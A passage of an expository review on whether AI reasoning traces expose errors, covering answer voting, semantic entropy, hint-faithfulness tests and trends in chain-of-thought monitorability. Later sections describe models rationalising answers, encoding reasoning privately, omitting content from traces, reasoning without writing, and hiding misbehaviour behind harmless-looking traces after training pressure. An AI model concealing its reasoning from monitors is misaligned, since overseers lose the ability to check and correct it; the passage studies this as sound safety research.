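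Readers may find it harder to understand how the steps fit together than to judge the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which steps in a reasoning text depended on which others. They averaged 29.0%, and nobody got more than half right. But the questions tested whether readers can tell what influenced the model, and a reader can spot a false step without knowing that.

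### Summaries and full traces

Most people who use commercial models see only a summary of the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a summary can leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper did not measure this, but if it is right, a user could see a neat paragraph in place of a trace that switched answers several times, and would miss any warning the switching gave.

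*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats with 559 people, who each attempted ten logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on half of them. People who saw a summary trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answer, but did no better on the problems. People who saw a full trace did worse. All three groups greatly overestimated their own scores.

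The poor result for full traces has other possible explanations. The traces came from GPT-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which does not reveal its full traces. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models' traces may still have differed in clarity.

How much a trace helps may also depend on who reads it. In *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (2026), Andres Algaba and colleagues had readers of different strength predict whether answers were correct. Yeadon and colleagues report that the value summaries and traces added changed substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. They caution that such predictions may partly reflect how hard the questions are. When their own monitors, Fable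 5 and Qwen3-32B, read the same 237 solutions, only Fable 5 could reliably tell sound solutions from flawed ones, which fits the idea that the reader's strength matters.

Length also makes it harder for human readers to find errors. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or returned to earlier steps. One participant looked for errors in the repetitive passages, treating repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Others searched the web or compared the steps with what they already knew.

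## Do repeated runs disagree when a model is wrong?

Someone who can't find an error by reading a trace can run the model again and compare the answers. Wrong answers tend to vary more between runs than right ones, and disagreement among eight runs is one of the better warning signs available. But models repeat many of their mistakes, and two Qwen3 models did so more when their reasoning mode was on.

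### Voting and semantic entropy

People usually combine repeated runs by taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer will almost always win a vote among many runs. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, although each run has the same 40% chance of being right.

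*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts by sampling at least 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small non-reasoning models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the average gain on questions where voting helped was larger than the average loss on questions where it hurt.

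Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar's team developed further in 2024, handles this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

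−Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while ten answers split five, three and two among three meanings give 1.03. High entropy is a warning of error. The method suits the arbitrary errors that Farquhar's team called confabulations, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then 0, as it is for a consistently right answer.

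### Errors that repeat in every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using short science and trivia questions. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. This table gives the range over four models and two sets of questions.

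| Signal | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same classifier, plus one reading a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

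Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. If every such error has an entropy of 0, none can rank as more suspicious than a right answer, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to fail.

How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent errors are. If they made up half of Llama's errors on the science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy over all errors would be about 0.67, halfway between 0.46 and 0.88. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Disagreement may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

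A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The method in the last row of the table feeds the first model's answer to a second model and gives the second model's internal activity to a classifier as extra evidence. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case.

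Repeated runs can mostly agree and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so an error was only slightly less likely when agreement was strong.

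If agreement below 80% counted as a warning, then by Ding's figures it would catch about 29% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and falsely flag about 17% of its right ones. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, it would catch about 53% of wrong answers and falsely flag about 24% of right ones. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but slightly less accurate.

These figures come from only one multiple-choice test and from models not trained to write reasoning traces. The people who ran the models also wrote their own prompts. Shuffling the answer options showed that part of the agreement came from the models' preference for certain positions in the list, which would not affect questions without options. In an exploratory comparison, some GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, so a second model is not always an independent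 check.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Neither Tan's team nor Ding could tell how reasoning affects repeated errors. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't settle this either, because the two usually differ in training data, size and much else. Althoubi avoided this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, so each comparison used the same parameters. The models answered each of the 1,171 problems in AIME, AMC, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro eight times. The study also included four models from two other families, for a total of 74,944 answers.

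His measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, four of the six agree, and the other two are unique. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 12/30 = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if all six differed. The table gives the average index over problems with at least two wrong answers. The last column covers only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes.

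| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Rise on shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.084 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.156 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.134 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.095 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.135 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | too few problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.129 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.097 |
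| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.088 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of this would be about 0.1%, but the comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only two models. Four of the rises were too uncertain to rule out chance on their own, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single comparison.

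The index also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to shared problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole effect. This check was needed because the models made fewer errors with reasoning on. On MATH-500, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on, and those 25 might have been problems with one tempting wrong answer.

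Althoubi also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a model that is right more often has fewer chances to produce different wrong answers.

Reasoning can raise the index without creating new repeated errors. Suppose that, with reasoning off, a model gives two right answers, three different wrong answers caused by careless slips, and the answer 12 three times because it misreads the question. The index is 6/30, or 0.2. If reasoning fixes the slips but not the misreading, the model gives five right answers and still answers 12 three times, so the index rises to 1. This would match what Tan's team saw in larger models, which lost their inconsistent errors but kept the self-consistent ones. Counting how often the same wrong answer appears with reasoning on and off would test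 this explanation.

### What reasoning does to voting

If wrong answers agree more, voting should correct fewer of them. But this doesn't matter when most of the answers to a problem are right, because the right answer then wins however the wrong ones are distributed. Althoubi therefore counted the problems with fewer than half of the answers right, which he calls the danger zone. Reasoning reduced their share in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The drop was largest on the mathematics contests and smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where the 8-billion-parameter model's share fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%.

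The danger zone overstates how many problems voting can decide, because it includes problems with no right answers. Among problems with one to three right answers out of eight, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for the four reasoning models and 14.4% for the other four. The lower rate for the reasoning models fits the idea that concentrated errors hurt voting, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

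On MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning models and the others. The raw accuracy gains, 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, are misleading because the reasoning models started with far fewer errors.

Althoubi found no significant benefit from giving more weight to answers that look more reliable. The study compared plain voting with six weightings, based on signals such as trace length and token probability, and with a seventh method that combined all six, across eight models and five tests. Of the 280 combinations, only five had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 14, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so it could rarely help. The study did not test methods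 that discard low-confidence answers before the vote.

Agreement is still a fairly good warning sign. This table gives its AUROC for the two Qwen3 models.

| Model | Tests | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B | Other four | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B | Other four | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Reasoning lowered the score in every row, though not on every test. On GPQA-Diamond, it made almost no difference. The entropy of the eight answers, a simple version of semantic entropy, scored an average of 0.828 to 0.879 over the five tests, depending on the model. If entropy values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of right answers would catch about 38–50% of wrong ones. With reasoning on, eight Qwen3 answers use about 50,000 tokens per problem.

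Lucky guesses also limit the score on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Even a perfect signal of what the model knows can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC is at most

K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a).

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA-Diamond answers, where random guessing would get 25%. By this formula, the model got only about 18% of the answers right without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which is less poor than it looks because the highest possible value was 0.735.

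Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment. When Llama-3-8B's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when they agreed least. But Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode, so switching one on can't explain his result. His models may have had concentrated errors for some other reason.

### Longer reasoning and scattered failures

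Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is total variance divided by total error across all questions. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and rises towards 1 as variance accounts for more of the error.

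The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models. For GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, they collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. They also gave the Claude and OpenAI models 30 attempts at each of 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and recorded which software tests each attempt passed.

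Incoherence was higher on questions where a model's traces were longer on average. Those questions were also harder, so the team then split the answers to each question into those with longer-than-median traces and those with shorter ones. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer traces. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions.

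The comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from the model losing track of its reasoning. Under either explanation, the pattern could still help someone who uses disagreement as a warning.

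A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This also suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make answers inconsistent. A model may write more on a particular run because that run has gone badly, while a larger budget gives every run more room to correct mistakes.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence too. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.5, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.125 and incoherence from 50% to 20%. Voting can't remove the bias because that error appears in every run.

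"Incoherence" here means variation across runs, not disorder within a trace. Thirty orderly traces that reach different answers would score high on incoherence, while thirty rambling ones that reach the same wrong answer would score zero. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply to the post, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

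Hägele and colleagues compared incoherence with one feature of the traces' text, how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" relative to the length of the trace. A higher rate went with more incoherence on MMLU, but there was no clear relationship on GPQA. Hesitation in a single trace therefore doesn't reliably predict whether another run would give a different answer.

### Do the two results conflict?

Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele's team compared longer and shorter traces with reasoning on. Reasoning could make wrong answers more alike overall, even if they vary more in the longest traces. This would fit Ghosal and colleagues' finding that answers vary more when a model has to keep reasoning.

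The two measures also differ. The collision index ignores right answers, but incoherence depends on how often the model is right. The connection is easiest to see with the Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele's team used. Represent each answer by a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Every wrong answer is then at a squared distance of 2 from the right one. If a model is wrong a fraction e of the time, its average error is 2e. If C is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, bias² works out as e²(1 + C). For a single question, therefore,

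incoherence = 1 − e(1 + C)/2.

Incoherence falls when wrong answers agree more, but it also falls when the error rate rises. On GPQA-Diamond, switching reasoning on cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 49.2% to 37.1% and raised its collision index from 0.650 to 0.771, meaning that its wrong answers agreed more. For a single question with these values, incoherence would still rise from 0.59 to 0.67 because of the lower error rate. Incoherence for the whole test would differ, because error rates vary between questions.

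Overall accuracy can't explain the result from comparing longer and shorter traces, since it was similar in both groups. The wrong answers after longer traces may have agreed with each other less, or the errors may have been spread over more questions. Spreading errors over more questions can raise incoherence even when the wrong answers agree. If a model is wrong half the time on each of two questions, always with the same wrong answer to each, its incoherence is 0.5. If it is always wrong on one question and always right on the other, its error rate is the same but its incoherence is 0. Computing the collision index separately for longer and shorter traces would show which explanation is right.

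The results are therefore compatible. They suggest that disagreement is more likely to reveal an error when the traces are long, but length is already a warning in many of those cases. An error that follows a short, orderly trace is more likely to recur across runs, so checking both disagreement and length can still miss it. This overlap may be one reason Althoubi's combination of agreement with five other signals, including length, was no better than agreement alone on the four tests he had not used to fit it.

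## Does the trace show what produced the answer, and will it keep doing so?

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, each time after an orderly trace, the error might still be detectable if the trace shows what led to it. Traces often contain such information, including some that the final answer leaves out. But some influences don't appear in the text, and the newest models can solve harder problems without writing any working, so their traces may become less informative.

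### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know what caused the answer. They can arrange the cause themselves, as psychologists did with the shoppers who chose between identical stockings. With a model, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only with the hint, the hint probably caused that answer, and a faithful trace should mention it.

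Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in April 2025. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain the omissions.

Planted hints are rare in ordinary use. A month earlier, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues had looked for rationalisation in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether, say, one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Some models tended to answer yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. Such contradictions ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. This kind of rationalisation was therefore rare in the best reasoning models, though the test can only find it when two answers conflict.

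*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) extended the hint test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and a reference to a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A program then searched the trace and the final answer for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

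| Where hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Hint words appeared in 33% of the answers and 88% of the traces. When a trace contained one, the answer had none 63% of the time (5,820 of 9,222). The share of cases with hint words only in the trace varied widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-oss-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word.

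The 88% figure probably overestimates how often traces acknowledge the hint's influence, because it comes from a word search. The search terms included "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. A trace may also mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the results depended heavily on the method. Hint words appeared in the trace or the answer in 97.6% of cases, but Claude Sonnet, judging whole traces in a companion study, rated only 53.9% as faithful. This difference in method may also explain much of the gap between Young's results and Anthropic's.

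The 11.8% is also uncertain because Young counted a response as influenced if it matched the hint's wrong answer, even if the model would have made that mistake anyway. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without a hint and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. About 10% of its responses would match the hint by chance, compared with 30% in the experiment. A hint that didn't affect the answer need not appear in the trace, so some of the 1,236 silent cases may not involve any influence.

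### Removing, rewording or replacing the trace

A hint test covers one influence that researchers already know about. They can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened traces, paraphrased them, added mistakes to them or replaced them with filler, and found that the answer changed in some cases but not others. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses similar changes to distinguish three faults, called pathologies.

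| Pathology | What the model does | How the test reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | Settles on an answer before the trace or early in it, then writes reasoning that leads there | The answer stays about as likely without the trace |
| Encoded reasoning | Uses the trace for its working, but in a private code instead of the ordinary meaning of the words | A paraphrase of the trace makes the answer less likely |
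| Internalised reasoning | Does the working internally as it writes, without expressing it in the text | The answer stays about as likely when filler replaces the trace |

The team turned each test into a score between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the answer after the original trace, and q is its probability without a trace, the score for removal is

(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q).

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model needed the trace, and a score near 0 that it didn't. If the trace raises the probability of the answer from 5% to 50%, the score is 0.62. But if the trace raises it from 90% to 99%, the score is 0.83, although the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without a trace. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the two probabilities.

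To check the tests, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to have each fault. The three tasks were rearranging strings of ones and zeros, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. For encoded reasoning on the island task, they replaced the digits in the training traces with the names of sea creatures. For internalised reasoning, they paired each question with a trace from a different task. For post-hoc rationalisation, they included the answer in the question.

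The scores told the three faults apart, but the team had trained each fault into the model deliberately and consistently. An ordinary model may have a mild form of one fault, or a mixture, which would be harder to recognise.

Of these three faults, only encoded reasoning is likely to look like gibberish. Models learned post-hoc rationalisation from correct derivations, and the irrelevant traces were orderly solutions to other problems. A trace can also be correct but unnecessary. A model that already knows the answer to an easy question may still write a sound argument for it, and a reader can check that argument whether or not it produced the answer.

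Even when a trace affects the answer, some parts may come too late to matter. Young cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that text has less and less influence on the answer after the first 70–85% of a trace. Boppana and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to show that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing. A late "let me check" may therefore be weak evidence that the model could still change its answer.

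### Can an unfaithful trace still be informative?

A model can follow a hint by copying one letter, which requires no written working, but many tasks are harder. On Liu and colleagues' three tasks, Qwen3-4B was right 15–18% of the time without a trace and at least 92.5% of the time with one. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a trace can be informative even if it is not fully faithful. Their argument is strongest for tasks like these, which the model usually gets wrong without a trace.

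A standard language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps, each depending on the last, it can complete before writing something. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A reader can follow these results if they are written in ordinary language.

The last condition doesn't always hold. The maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on swapped logs needed their logs to do well, but the logs described the wrong mazes. The argument also covers only the steps that a model can't do without writing them down, so a trace might contain every line of a long calculation but omit the hint that led the model to choose its method.

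*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability, so a hard question doesn't guarantee an informative trace either. Some questions may be hard because they require obscure knowledge, which a longer trace can't supply. On others, the model may write a long trace but become confused.

The same paper found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make traces more informative. However, higher monitorability often coincided with less attention from the answer to the trace. Attention is only a rough measure of influence, but this result suggests that a trace can become more useful to a reader while the answer depends on it less.

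OpenAI's earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer traces were easier to monitor. It measured monitorability by multiplying a monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% scores 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. So although a long trace is a warning sign, it also gives a monitor more evidence to examine.

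### Solving harder problems without writing

If a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, its trace need not show how it reached the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with mathematics problems, rating each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need to solve it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results AISI published in December 2026. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models took.

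AISI had made an earlier estimate for Astra when OpenAI released the model in September. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, puts that estimate at about 30 minutes and notes AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated it. Contamination means that the test problems, or very similar ones, were in the training data. But even if the later figure is double the true one, the true one would be 20 minutes, still more than three times the previous best.

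In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute had predicted this kind of weakening in May.

Most of this work is about whether a monitor could catch a model doing something harmful. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also lists mistakes as something monitoring should detect, and unwritten reasoning makes those harder to find. In the train example, a reader can see the false step in "the train arrives 15 minutes before that". If the trace contained only "the journey takes 3 hours 45 minutes", readers would have to solve the problem themselves to discover that the answer was wrong.

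### Why unwritten reasoning is improving

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several parts of a model's development affect how well it solves problems without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Both are proxies for monitorability, and a rise in either suggests that the trace will be less reliable as evidence.

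The first proxy improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model's perplexity falls from 8 to 4 when the probability it gives every correct token rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity after initial training do better without a trace once their training is complete.

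This is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity may also be larger or have better training data. But developers would find the effect hard to avoid, because the first stage of training works by lowering perplexity. The effect can arise even if no one rewards short or uninformative traces.

Some changes to a model's architecture also helped it reason without writing. Recurrent depth may be one such change. It passes data through the same layers more than once before the model writes the next token. The extra steps of computation per token weaken the argument that the model has to write intermediate results.

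According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, but OpenAI thinks this has had little effect on monitorability and attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence. The commentary estimates, however, that a model with Astra's general abilities would score 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's test, far below 30, so something else probably changed as well. The disagreement matters because developers can choose a different architecture but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

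### Control over what the trace contains

The second proxy, control, is how often a model follows an instruction about its trace, such as to write only in lower-case letters. A model that can't do this even when asked is less likely to have composed its trace for a reader's benefit.

Until recently, models were poor at controlling their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The frontier models followed the instruction about their reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Models also had less control when they reasoned for longer.

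Astra did much better. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, according to system card figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Comparing traces of similar length matters because Astra usually writes less than earlier models, and short traces are easier to control.

AISI found a similar trend when it told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, 凤凰网科技 reports, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure how well models can omit content when told to, not how often they do so without an instruction.

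OpenAI's two studies report different effects of reinforcement learning on control. In the earlier study, it cut a small Olmo model's control score more than tenfold. In the November study, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could both increase control. The earlier model learned only from mathematics problems, which don't reward following instructions about style. Training on a wider range of tasks might have a different effect, so the two results may be compatible.

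A false-alarm rate or recall measured in tests may also not hold in ordinary use if models write differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

### When users see only a summary

Hidden traces are becoming harder to recover. In November 2026, OpenAI described new measures to stop outsiders from extracting its models' hidden reasoning and using it to train competing models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to recover reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

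In its own experiment, OpenAI trained student models on coding and computer-security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from summaries. This is indirect evidence that summaries lose useful information. But the details that help a student model learn may differ from those that help a person notice a mistake, so we can't tell from the experiment how many warnings a summary would omit.

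O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. He thinks the trace is often the first sign that something is going wrong. OpenAI's concern about copying is also reasonable, because distillation works well. A company could partly address both concerns by checking the full trace itself and telling the customer if the trace looped or switched answers. The customer would have to trust the company's detector but would at least get the warning.

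### Training that removes the warning sign

Developers have good reasons to discourage long or repetitive traces, which cost money and delay the answer. But if training reduces these traces faster than it reduces failures, the remaining failures will be harder to detect.

Yi and colleagues' reward for shorter responses raised accuracy on AIME problems but lowered it on more varied tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) names compression of the trace as one kind of training that can weaken a trace's connection to what the model does. Along with OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, this suggests that a strong length penalty can make a trace less informative.

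The evidence on repetition is less direct. Lazaridis and colleagues' edits removed loops but didn't supply the missing facts, and Lee and colleagues' training reduced abandoned approaches but improved accuracy little. Neither team, however, penalised repetition during training.

To find out whether a penalty has this effect, developers could test a model on the same questions before and after training, and count the wrong answers with and without the warning sign. Suppose the model first gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of them with loops, and later gives 90, 10 of them with loops. The recall of loops has fallen from 60% to 11%, and wrong answers without loops have doubled from 40 to 80. If developers reported only that loops had fallen by five-sixths, this would look like a large improvement.

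Training can change a trace even when the reward depends only on the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when developers reward outputs that look safe. The model may generalise from safe-looking outputs to safe-looking traces. Also, because each token depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking output more likely, and rewarding the output would then reinforce that style of trace. Rewarding answers that look confident could perhaps have the same effect, though the paper is about safety. Two changes to the training method improved both task performance and monitorability compared with ordinary training.

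### Training for informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it might also be able to make them more so. Anwar and colleagues added a stage of training that increases the mutual information between the trace and the output. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single question, it is

I = H(answer) − H(answer | trace),

where H(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer before someone sees the trace, and H(answer | trace) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the trace always makes clear which answer will follow, the mutual information is one bit. If the traces before A and B look the same, it is zero.

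The team first tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative through training, and it recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved monitorability in models without this damage, and monitors that read the traces became better at predicting unsafe behaviour.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee a faithful or readable trace. A trace can predict the answer perfectly even if it rationalises an answer the model has already chosen or is written in a consistent private code. However, the team found that reasoning that affected the answer became more common, which suggests that the models weren't just stating their answers earlier.

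The measure also cannot show whether a trace explains a repeated error. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on every run, the trace has no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information for that question is zero whatever the trace contains. A method that scored each question separately would therefore not reward the trace for explaining that error. The gains may also not carry over to wrong answers, because predicting unsafe behaviour is a different task from finding a false step.

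A more direct approach is to reward traces that help a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested this alongside two methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. All three could raise measured monitorability across several models and monitors, though by varying amounts. The paper's two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

Rewarding a monitor's success may teach the model to write what the monitor looks for. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising "bad thoughts" in traces led models to write harmless-looking traces while they continued to misbehave. OpenAI says it avoids direct training pressure on the traces of its frontier models. Mutual information may be a safer target because it doesn't reward a trace for looking good to a monitor, but it still puts pressure on the trace. A fair test would use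 monitors that weren't used in training and would include wrong answers whose causes the researchers had planted.
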